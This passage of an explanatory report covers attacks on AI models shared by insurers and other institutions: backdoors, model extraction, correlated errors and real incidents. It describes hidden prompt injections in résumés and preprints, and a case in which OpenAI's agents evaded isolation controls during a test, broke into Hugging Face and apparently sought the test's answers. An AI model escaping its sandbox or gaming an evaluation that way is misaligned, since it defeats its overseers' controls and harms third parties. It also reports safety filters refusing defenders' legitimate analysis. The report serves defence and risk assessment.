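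*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack hidden entirely in the program code supplied with a model. The code searches a customer's private data for secrets during fine-tuning, and does not need to alter the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Fine-tuning the model on the customer's own computers would not prevent the attack.

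*Patronus* (2025), a paper on identifying and removing backdoors in foundation models, sets out several conditions a backdoor must meet to reach the products built on such a model. The model must perform well on standard tests, and the backdoor must survive each customer's fine-tuning and work on tasks the attacker may never have seen.

One way to do this is through the foundation model's internal representation of a document, which is a long list of numbers. A customer can add a small final layer that turns these numbers into a decision, such as whether to pay a claim. If the trigger makes the foundation model produce the same numbers for every document that contains it, the customer's layer will make the same decision for all of them, even if the customer trained that layer on clean data.

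The attacker may not be able to choose that decision. Each insurer trained its own final layer, so the same trigger might lead one insurer's system to pay a claim and another's to investigate it. He would have to submit a claim to each insurer to find out how its system responds. A shared fault can therefore affect many products without benefiting the attacker equally in each.

Backdoors can also spread from one model to another through training data. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), a survey of image-generating methods, describes an experiment in which a poisoned image generator produced pictures containing hidden triggers, and a second model trained on those pictures inherited the backdoor. An insurer that trained its damage model on generated photographs of damaged cars could face a similar risk, although most of the evidence comes from one type of generator.

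Organisations may also share prompts, the instructions given to a model. *BAPLe++* (2026) tested backdoored prompts for medical image models. Prompts made for one radiology model worked almost as well on another, but the attack was much weaker when prompts made for the second model were used on the first.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

A customer who changes all of a foundation model's weights, instead of adding a final layer, may overwrite the backdoor by accident, but the backdoor can also survive, as it did in the news classifier above. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a deliberate cleaning method on Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The model worked as an agent that could, for example, send money and delete files. Triggers included a city's name and the use of a particular language.

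The researchers first planted a backdoor unknown to the imagined defender. The defender then added a second backdoor, hoping it would replace the hidden one, and finally trained the model to ignore his own trigger. In 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original trigger still worked at least partly, or it set off the defender's planted behaviour instead.

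Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. The original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs with one version of this training and in 14 of 18 runs with another. Backdoors were harder to remove when the attacker had planted several together.

These results suggest that cleaning can work, but they do not cover ordinary fine-tuning, where the customer isn't trying to remove anything. Huang and colleagues also tested only one fairly small model. They could check whether the cleaning had worked because they knew the original trigger, which a customer would not know. They still found traces of that trigger in the internal calculations of a cleaned model that behaved normally.

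### Copying a model through its answers

Every answer from a model gives an outsider some information about how it works. Suppose a fraud score depends on the claim's size in thousands of pounds, a, and the policy's age in years, y:

score = w₁a + w₂y + b.

The attacker knows this form but not the two weights, w₁ and w₂, or the intercept, b. He submits three cases and sees their exact scores.

| Claim | Policy age | Score |
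| --- | --- | --- |
| £1,000 | 2 years | 16 |
| £2,000 | 2 years | 26 |
| £1,000 | 5 years | 10 |

The first two cases differ only by £1,000 and their scores differ by 10, so w₁ is 10. The first and third differ only by three years and the score falls by 6, so w₂ is −2. Substituting these values into the first case gives 16 = 10 − 4 + b, so b is 10. The attacker can now calculate every score without submitting another claim. If the insurer automatically pays claims that score below 30, he knows that a claim on a two-year-old policy must stay below £2,400.

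A linear score with d inputs has d weights and an intercept, so d + 1 exact scores are enough to recover them all if the queries are independent, meaning that none of the resulting equations can be derived from the others. Three claims of £1,000, £2,000 and £3,000, all on two-year-old policies, would fail this test because the effect of the policy's age could not be worked out from them.

Rounding makes copying the model harder but does not prevent it. If the insurer rounds scores to whole numbers, an estimate of w₁ from two claims £1,000 apart can be off by up to 1. Using claims £10,000 apart reduces the possible error to 0.1, as long as the insurer accepts claims that differ this much.

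In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied models that they had trained in their own accounts on commercial services run by Amazon and BigML. The same d + 1 method works for logistic regression, because a simple formula converts its probabilities back into linear scores. For decision trees, they used the detailed confidence values returned with each answer to work out which branch a case had followed.

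Researchers copied a decision tree trained on the German credit data with 1,150 queries in about ten and a half minutes. The copy agreed with the original on every case tested. At BigML's minimum prices at the time, the queries would have cost between about 12 cents and $6, depending on the subscription. When the service returned only the final classification, the researchers' methods could still match models on more than 99% of possible inputs, but sometimes needed up to 100 times as many queries.

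Later research has used explanations to reduce the number of queries. An explanation might show how much the score would change if each input rose slightly. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, points out that for a linear model these changes are the weights, so a single explanation reveals all of them. In the example, one score with this explanation would reveal as much as the three scores in the table.

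*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents a method for copying a model from explanations such as "you would have been approved if you had asked for £2,000 less", which show the attacker exactly where a decision changes. The researchers tested it on several data sets, including the German credit data and records of credit card defaults. According to *SoK*, it can copy a decision tree exactly, often with a small fraction of the queries needed by Tramèr and colleagues' method. But it requires precise explanations, and a refusal letter that says only "insufficient income" reveals much less.

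*Cutpurse* (2026) describes a method for models that return less precise explanations. The attacker starts with a few sample cases, changes the inputs that are most important according to the explanation, and records each new answer. He then trains his own model on the results.

Organisations must therefore balance openness against secrecy. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) examines how to give people a faithful explanation when a model rejects their insurance claim or their application for a loan or job, without making the model easy to copy. People have a strong reason to want these explanations, so withholding them has a drawback even if it improves security.

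Providers also cannot easily spot someone who is copying a model. *Caliber* (2026) notes that an attacker's queries can resemble a legitimate heavy user's in volume and content. NIST warns that determined attackers can get around query limits and checks for suspicious queries.

### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker with a copy of the model can test forgeries on it without the insurer seeing the failures. Suppose the insurer's fraud model passes 5% of a forger's claims, or about one success for every 19 failures. If he submits only claims that pass his copy, and 80% of these also pass the real model, he fails only once for every four successes. The insurer then refuses fewer claims and has fewer clues that an attack is under way.

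An attacker can use an imperfect copy of the model. It mainly needs to match the real model on the cases he wants to submit. In a simulation by Paladini and colleagues, the attacker stole money even when he knew little about the detector he was imitating. If the insurer retrains the model, the attacker has to update his copy.

A motor claimant would find it difficult to extract an insurer's fraud model because she normally sees only whether the insurer pays, and each query requires another claim. The pricing model is easier to study because an online quotation page returns a precise price for whatever details a visitor enters.

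A shared supplier can make fraud much easier for a claimant. If 20 insurers license the same damage model and the supplier sells access to anyone, a forger can open his own account and test photographs without filing a claim. The insurers would have no record of his attempts.

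## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Buying from different suppliers protects a group of insurers only if the suppliers' models fail on different cases. Researchers have tested this mostly on language models, by giving many of them the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. Even models from rival companies share far more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent. Researchers have much less evidence about the models that insurers and banks fit to their own records.

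### Separate programs that failed together

Software engineers had this problem decades earlier. To make critical software more reliable, several teams can write the same program separately and use the majority answer, which works best if the teams' mistakes are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of that assumption in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. Most versions hardly ever failed, but when one did, others failed on the same input much more often than they would have if failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were harder, and people working separately had made mistakes in those same parts.

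Language models that write software show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining different models made simultaneous failures less common, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

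### How to count shared mistakes

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong. If their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 40 questions (20% of 20%). If both are in fact wrong on 90, the correlation between their errors, which would be 0 if they were independent, is

(0.09 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.31.

Researchers also count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If two models both miss the same 90 four-option questions, and each picks at random among the three wrong options, they will agree on about 30. If they agree on 54, the rate is 60%, nearly double the 33% expected by chance.

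When an insurer uses models to decide whether to pay a claim or investigate it, each claim has only one possible wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The useful comparison for that insurer is between the 90 shared errors and the expected 40. Whether models give the same wrong answer matters more for outputs with many possible values, such as a repair estimate.

The one-in-three baseline is often too low because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one attracts 80% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 10% each, two unrelated models will agree 66% of the time when both are wrong (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects the baseline because models favour options in certain positions on the list.

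Differences in difficulty also increase the number of shared errors. Suppose half of 1,000 questions are hard, and two models get every easy question right but independently miss 40% of the hard ones. They will both be wrong on about 80 questions, compared with 40 if their errors were independent across all the questions. An attacker can exploit a shared error whatever its cause. The cause matters more to a buyer, because changing supplier may avoid a flaw that comes from shared training data but won't help with a case that misleads every model.

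### The largest comparison

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Rate if wrong answers were random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
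| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The random rate is lower on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than random answers would, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

Other things being equal, having the same developer raised the agreement rate between two models by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. Sharing a base architecture raised it by about eight points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agreed more. Accuracy had a larger effect on Helm. According to the regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%.

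One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought both as a safeguard would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

Accurate models may agree more because the questions they still get wrong are the hard ones, where a wrong option can be nearly right. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models look wrong on the same questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a test where 15 small models estimated numerical quantities. It found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key, but removing those items changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%.

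Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking each other. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

### Newer models

The newest models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two written answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Taking a majority vote raised accuracy only to 93.3%. On 300 pairs about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, below the models' average of 71%.

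Difficulty does not seem to explain most of this correlation. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard each pair was for a group of smaller models, and the correlation among leading models on the 400 pairs hardly changed. That adjustment would not account for pairs that are hard only for the strongest models.

Errors were much less correlated between leading models and smaller, freely downloadable ones, at 0.07. But the smaller models were also wrong far more often, which makes them less useful as a second opinion than the low correlation suggests. The table shows approximately what the reported averages imply for a leading model that is right 89% of the time.

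| Second model | Share of the first model's errors it gets right | Share of the first model's correct answers it disputes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading model from another company | 52% | 6% |
| A smaller, downloadable model | 57% | 33% |
| An independent model with 89% accuracy | 89% | 11% |

The small model catches only slightly more errors than the other leading model, and it disagrees with a third of the correct answers. An insurer would have to pay someone to review all those disagreements. Correlation alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a second model.

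Shared errors also occur in tasks closer to the motor insurer's. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' correctness was 0.67 if they belonged to the same family and 0.53 if they did not. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

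Some high error correlations are weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It measured error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 0 or 1. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes.

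Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. They gave 38 models ten sets of questions and, for each pair, used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong option was to be chosen. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs averaged about 0.14. This is above chance, but much smaller than the gap between 60% and 33%. The baseline also removes errors that nearly every model tends to make, which are the ones an attacker would most like to find.

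Knowing who supplies two models is an unreliable way to predict whether they make the same mistakes. Models from the same family shared more errors in the image test, but not clearly more in the numerical estimates. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, Google's Gemini models were about as correlated with one another as leading models from different companies were. Tieman and Markou suggest comparing the models' ordinary writing instead. They measured how much better a program compressed one model's text when it could reuse patterns from another's. Pairs whose text had fewer patterns in common tended to share fewer errors, although the relationship was modest.

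### People rejected by every system

Research on shared errors began partly out of concern for people who are turned down everywhere. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of "outcome homogenization", the extent to which separate systems give the same person the same result. They found evidence that shared training components could increase it. A year later Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems in use and found that some people received a wrong result from every system available. Neither project focused on today's large language models.

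Kim and colleagues later tested language models in a simulated job market where each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). If all 20 used one model, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none. Using different models helped applicants a great deal, but just five or six firms choosing at random would have left about the same share without an interview.

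Rejection by every firm isn't necessarily an error, since some applicants don't suit the job. In another simulation with a limited number of jobs, firms made their best hires when each used one of five recent models, all from different developers. Those models made more similar decisions than a random mix of models did, but their greater accuracy more than made up for the similarity.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined when this similarity arises. It compared base models from ten developers, trained mainly to predict text, with versions the developers had trained further to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented candidates for a job. At least nine of the ten base models rejected the same candidate in 5.6% of cases, compared with 17.3% for the instruction-trained versions. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the figure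 would have been about 1%.

Most of the increase probably came from the finished models giving more weight to qualifications, which an employer would want. But those models also shared a bias against older candidates. Candidates over 40 were rejected by all of them in 20.1% of cases, compared with 14.5% for younger candidates. These percentages may not apply to commercial hiring software, because all ten models were open models of moderate size and were given short structured profiles instead of full résumés.

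### Whether a deceptive input works on another model

Two models can make the same ordinary mistakes without falling for the same attack, so researchers have to measure transfer separately.

Inputs designed to fool one model can also fool others. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues altered pictures of handwritten digits to fool simple models they had trained themselves. The same pictures fooled a model hosted by Amazon 96% of the time and one hosted by Google 89% of the time. Attacks on language models have had more varied results. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to develop strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests. The strings worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time, on GPT-4 about half the time and on Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Those models are now obsolete, but the results suggest that how well an attack carries over depends heavily on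 the model it is used against.

In the earlier test on a live fraud detector, which is closer to insurance, only 13.6% of the payments prepared on a substitute model got automatic approval. In the example of 20 insurers with different models, an attack developed on one had to transfer to the others at least 47% of the time to be profitable. The digit attacks would easily have met that threshold, unlike the payment attack. The calculation depends on the transfer rate between two insurers' models, which neither experiment measured.

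### A market where agreement did not last

If different models all favour the same option, the consequences depend partly on what happens after they choose. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 language-model agents hired trucks from 20 carriers every day for a month. The agents saw each carrier's price, customer rating, size and specialisation.

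On the first day, a single carrier received up to 38 of the 50 requests. When the set of carriers stayed the same, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all chose the same carrier most often. In the case that Ezaki and colleagues describe in detail, this was a sensible choice because that carrier was the cheapest of the well-established, highly reliable ones.

The agreement then weakened. The favourite carrier soon ran out of trucks, so its price rose and the remaining loads went to the agents' second and third choices. In the standard version of the market, which used only OpenAI's model, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from an average of 79% on the first day to about 42%. Random choice would have given them 18%. As choices spread out, the average price paid rose from 0.53 to 0.96 units. When prices adjusted more slowly, the favourite lost its position later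 but ended the month in much the same place.

Splitting the agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect on concentration. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced the top three's share to 29% and doubled the shippers' average gain. However, all the agents used the same prompt template and differed only in their stated priorities. Real companies would write their own instructions, so Ezaki and colleagues regard the first-day agreement as an upper bound.

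Insurance claims have no capacity limit comparable to a carrier running out of trucks. Unless insurers warn one another about a forgery or a supplier repairs its model, nothing in the market makes the later decisions differ.

### What this means for an insurer's own model

Agreement between models on benchmarks is most relevant to an insurer that uses a language model to read accident reports or a supplier's image model to assess photographs. It is weak evidence about a gradient boosting model the insurer has trained on its own claims. Language models learn from much of the same public text, but two insurers can have different customers, records and definitions of fraud.

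*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why trained models can fail together. Chance events during training can cause an error, which retraining on the same data may correct. The data may also lack the examples needed to get a case right, and then every model trained on it may fail.

If one past claim in 10,000 involves a particular kind of forgery, a random sample of 10,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. If 20 insurers train their models on the same sample, there is a 37% chance that none of them has an example of it. If each insurer uses its own independent sample of that size, the chance is about two in a billion. But separate samples don't protect against a technique invented after all the insurers trained their models, because none of the samples includes it.

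Insurers' records may also be less independent than they seem. Two companies can buy data from the same claims database, or employ adjusters who learned the same rules for recognising fraud. Their models would then have the same gaps even if they shared no code.

Using a different type of model may not prevent shared mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models built for grading text. When one of the cheaper models was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of their verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%. Some of this agreement may reflect doubtful human grades, since many of the confident errors were on items the human graders had disagreed on.

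An insurer with a record of its own model's mistakes can measure how many of them a second model repeats. Suppose random audits have found 40 forgeries that the insurer's fraud model passed, and the second model passes 5% of forgeries in general. If the two models' errors were independent, the second would pass about two of the 40. If it passes 20, it catches only half of what the first one misses, regardless of who supplies it or how it scores on a benchmark.

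## Recorded attacks on decision systems in use

Criminals have deceived models in use for money, mostly by giving them false material rather than by calculating alterations to their inputs, as researchers do. Recorded methods include animated photographs, hidden text, a forged news report and, probably, a heated thermometer. Intruders have also broken into AI suppliers, but in the best-known cases they took data or passwords and did not change the models' answers. There is no well-documented public case of a criminal corrupting decisions at many institutions by altering a model they share. Such attacks may be rare, or the victims may not have noticed them.

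### False faces on a Chinese tax platform

*AI getting hacked*, a short article by the reinsurer Swiss Re, cites the Wall Street Journal in reporting that two Chinese citizens tricked facial recognition in a government tax system in 2018 and stole US$77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* gives a similar figure, but as the face value of the group's fake tax invoices, which prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district put at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million).

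Chinese businesses use official invoices to support tax deductions, so a dishonest business will pay a fee for a false one. The forger earns this fee, not the invoice's face value. At a hypothetical rate of 3% of face value, the group would have earned 15 million yuan (about US$2.3 million), which is consistent with the newspaper's statement that the fraudsters made millions of yuan. The government's loss depends on how much tax the buyers avoided.

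The two people prosecuted, surnamed Wu and Zhou, bought high-definition photographs and personal information on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos of faces nodding, blinking and opening their mouths. Facial recognition systems require movements like these to check that a living person is present. One suspect said they then used a special phone that sent the system the prepared video instead of a picture from its camera. The system accepted the video, which allowed their shell company to issue invoices.

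The face-matching software may have worked correctly, because the face in the video did belong to the person named. The mistake was to assume that the video came from a live camera. Neither a more accurate face matcher nor a second one given the same video would have fixed this.

The evidence for the case is fairly good, since it led to a prosecution and a suspect described the method, but the published accounts are not independent. The South China Morning Post relied on the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph and a notice from the prosecutors, and The Star's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* (2021) reprints the Post's report. It is less clear how investigators caught the pair. They had operated since 2018 and the prosecutors' notice dates from January 2021, so the fraud may have lasted two years or more.

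### A false news report

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost about $136 billion in value within minutes. It recovered almost as quickly once AP staff and the White House denied the report. The Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility, and US prosecutors charged members of the group in 2016.

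The hoax and the fall in prices are not in doubt, but the role of trading programs is less certain. Because prices fell so fast, commentators blamed programs that scan the news for alarming words. Other programs respond only to prices, and may have sold or stopped buying because the market was already falling. People who read the tweet could also have sold. Nobody can distinguish the effects of these groups using the price record alone.

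The $136 billion was a temporary fall in market value, not money the hackers stole. Investors who sold near the bottom took the lasting losses, and the people who bought from them gained.

The error lasted only minutes because reporters and officials in the building could see that nothing had exploded, which gave investors a source of information independent of the tweet. A false report about something harder to check, such as a company's unpublished accounts, might mislead programs for much longer.

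### A temperature sensor in Paris

In April 2026 somebody seems to have tampered with a weather sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport to win bets. Polymarket, a betting platform, used the sensor to settle bets on each day's highest temperature in Paris. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that the sensor suddenly reached 22°C on the evening of 6 April, after an afternoon that averaged 18°C. One user won $14,000 by betting on 22°C. On 15 April the sensor reached 22°C again, and a user won $20,000.

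*L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), from the French technology site Clubic, reports that the temperature on 6 April rose four degrees in 12 minutes and started to fall five minutes later. Other stations recorded nothing similar. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) adds that betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for Paris temperatures that month.

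Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering with a data-processing system. The circumstantial evidence is strong, but by late April nobody had confirmed a cause or reported an arrest. The popular theory that the culprit used a battery-powered hairdryer is a guess. Accounts also differ on some details. Clubic puts the first bet at 21°C and the winnings at $16,500, but its total of $34,000 matches the lower figure for the winnings that Kennedy and colleagues give.

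Members of Infoclimat, an association of weather enthusiasts, noticed the 6 April spike the same evening and flagged it, but nobody acted on the warning in time. Nine days later the sensor produced another suspicious reading, and Polymarket users again won money on it.

The sensor stood beside a public road, behind a barrier one metre high, with no surveillance camera pointed at it. On 19 April Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget, another airport near Paris. An analyst quoted by Clubic objected that this only replaced one exposed data point with another. If the platform had used the middle reading from three stations, readings of 18, 22 and 18 would have given 18°C, and a cheat would have had to heat two sensors to change the result.

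Polymarket applied a fixed rule to a false reading, so no predictive model made a mistake in this case. Some insurance works the same way. A parametric policy pays a set amount when a measurement, such as rainfall or wind speed, passes an agreed level, and the insurer does not inspect any damage. If such a policy relied on one poorly guarded station, a dishonest customer could gain far more than $34,000.

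The airport sensor also supplies readings to airlines and pilots, although neither Clubic nor Kennedy and colleagues describe any effect on a flight or forecast. A forecasting centre could check a brief spike at one station against readings from neighbouring stations, as the enthusiasts did. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether anyone could carry out Imgrund and colleagues' satellite attack, which spreads tiny changes across a whole forecast.

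### Hidden text in applications and research papers

Employers and staffing companies have found many résumés with hidden text that only software is likely to read. In October 2025, the New York Times reported estimates from two companies. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, said about 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of the year contained such text. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, said it found hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scanned with AI.

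The two companies may have counted different things, since hidden text can be a list of skills rather than an instruction to a language model. They also counted only the text they detected. Their figures are good evidence that people attempt this kind of deception, but don't show how many applicants got an interview because of it. The harm is also unclear. An employer might waste an hour interviewing a weak candidate, and a stronger one might miss out without ever learning why.

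Some researchers have tried to manipulate peer review, in which experts judge papers for journals and conferences. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before publication) contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. One instruction asked for a positive review only. The authors hid the instructions in white or tiny text, which a reader can reveal by selecting it.

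These papers were public, so they are easy to verify. It is much harder to find out whether the instructions changed any reviews, because most reviews are confidential and a favourable one might have been favourable anyway. One professor defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI, but an instruction to praise the paper would not expose such reviewers and would reward their laziness.

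Organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, used hidden instructions to detect reviews written with language models. They put text into submitted papers that told a language model to include particular phrases in its review. In March 2026 they announced that they had found the phrases in 795 reviews by people who had agreed not to use language models, and had rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. The phrases did not affect the reviewers' judgements, but their appearance shows that language models had followed instructions hidden in papers and that hundreds of reviewers had submitted the output without removing the phrases.

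### Photographs in insurance claims

Insurers say customers increasingly submit edited or generated photographs. Allianz's British business reported in 2024 that cases involving manipulated images, videos and documents had risen by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23. In one case, a fraudster copied a picture of a tradesman's van from social media, added a crack to the bumper and submitted the image with a false repair bill.

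The example shows that such fraud exists, but the 300% increase is hard to interpret without the number of cases. It could be a rise from 10 to 40 or from 1,000 to 4,000. Better detection could also explain the whole increase. If customers submitted 1,000 forgeries each year and the insurer caught 10% of them one year and 40% the next, its count would rise from 100 to 400, which is also a 300% increase.

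Insurers have reasons to publicise these cases, since warnings may deter fraud and fraud helps to explain higher premiums. Companies that sell detection software also benefit from these warnings. These incentives are a reason to ask how the insurers made their counts, though they do not make the counts false.

Industry fraud totals do not show how often forged pictures deceive insurers' systems. The Association of British Insurers, the industry's trade body, reported that its members detected 98,400 fraudulent general insurance claims worth £1.16 billion in 2024. That total includes exaggerated injuries and staged crashes as well as false pictures, and it covers only detected fraud. Insurers have usually avoided a loss when they catch a forged photograph, and the total omits forgeries that both their models and their staff accept.

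Public counts also seldom show whether a model accepted a photo before somebody caught the fraud. If an adjuster looked at the photo first, the case is evidence of dishonest customers but not of a weakness in an automated system. Swiss Re's example of an attack on a motor claims model, in which a sticker on a car makes the model misjudge the damage, is hypothetical.

### Spammers who tried to retrain a filter

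Email services are an obvious target for data poisoning because users can mark messages as spam or genuine. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote that attackers had made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. The attackers reported huge numbers of spam messages as genuine, hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

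The attackers needed only many accounts and the ordinary button for reporting a mistake. Google's description of the attack is credible because the company could see the reports arriving, but outsiders cannot check how much spam got through as a result.

### Break-ins at AI suppliers

Attackers who break into an AI supplier can often reach many customers at once. This resembles the danger of a shared model, but the intruder may only want passwords or customer records. Unlike an attack on a prediction, such a theft doesn't change the answers that people act on. The table lists five well-documented incidents.

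| Supplier or software | Way in | What the attackers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch test versions, December 2022 | A false package with the name of a genuine component | Collected files and login keys from developers' computers |
| Ultralytics, December 2024 | The automated system that builds new releases | Added a program that mined cryptocurrency |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen access tokens | Copied customer records and searched them for passwords |
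| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Stolen publishing credentials | Added code that collected passwords and keys |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A malicious dataset | Took credentials and read internal and customer datasets |

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies gave it access to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database, using a token, which is a digital key that lets one program use another without a password. Google's security researchers reported that an attacker used stolen tokens to copy records between 8 and 18 August 2025. The theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations, and several large security companies confirmed they were victims.

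The theft shows how much damage one supplier can do to its customers, but it did not depend on Drift being an AI product. A calendar program with the same access would have served the attacker equally well. The attacker also did not need Drift to give anyone a wrong answer, so it would be a mistake to count the 700 organisations as victims of a corrupted prediction.

The package attacks put malicious code closer to the models. PyTorch is software for building neural networks, Ultralytics publishes popular image-recognition software, and LiteLLM passes a customer's requests to models from many suppliers. Malicious code in any of the three could in principle change a model's answers. In LiteLLM, for example, it ran inside a program that handles both the requests and the replies. If an insurer had used LiteLLM to request damage estimates, an attacker might have added £1,000 to every estimate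 for one garage.

The attackers instead took passwords and computing power, which were probably easier to turn into money. A stolen password can be sold whichever company it belongs to, but a false damage estimate is valuable only to someone who knows how the insurer uses it and has a claim ready. These cases show that attackers could have corrupted predictions at many organisations, but not that they did so.

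### Whether anyone altered a model on Hugging Face

Developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face's website, so an intruder who secretly replaced a popular model might affect thousands of products. In July 2026 an intruder reached the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset exploited weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The intruder ran code on one machine, collected credentials and moved into several groups of internal computers over a weekend.

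The intruder at Hugging Face was a group of OpenAI's AI agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that, during a test of their hacking ability, its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later concluded that they seemed to focus more on finding out how the test's scoring worked.

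Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public model. It also said in its first disclosure that the packages and other software it distributes were clean. According to the later reconstruction, the agents read some search records and five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to hacking tests. No other customer-facing models, datasets or packages were affected.

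This is good evidence, though Hugging Face was both the victim and the main investigator. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not prove the intruder could not have published one, and that finding no database changes on the machines examined does not rule out changes on others.

Customers can partly check for themselves. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A company that had recorded a model's hash before 9 July could compare it with the hash of a new download. If the two matched, the model would be unchanged. A mismatch would need an explanation, but might only mean that the developer had released an update. Like a digital signature, the check cannot reveal a backdoor that the developer planted.

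Some people upload harmful models to Hugging Face without breaking into the site. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two model files there that connected the user's computer to an outside machine when opened. The danger came from ordinary malicious code in the files, not from a model trained to give false answers.

Hugging Face's response to the intrusion also showed that it depended on outside models. Its staff tried to analyse the intruder's commands with leading commercial models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours. They estimated that it would usually take days. They had not planned for the refusals, so they were fortunate that a capable replacement was available.

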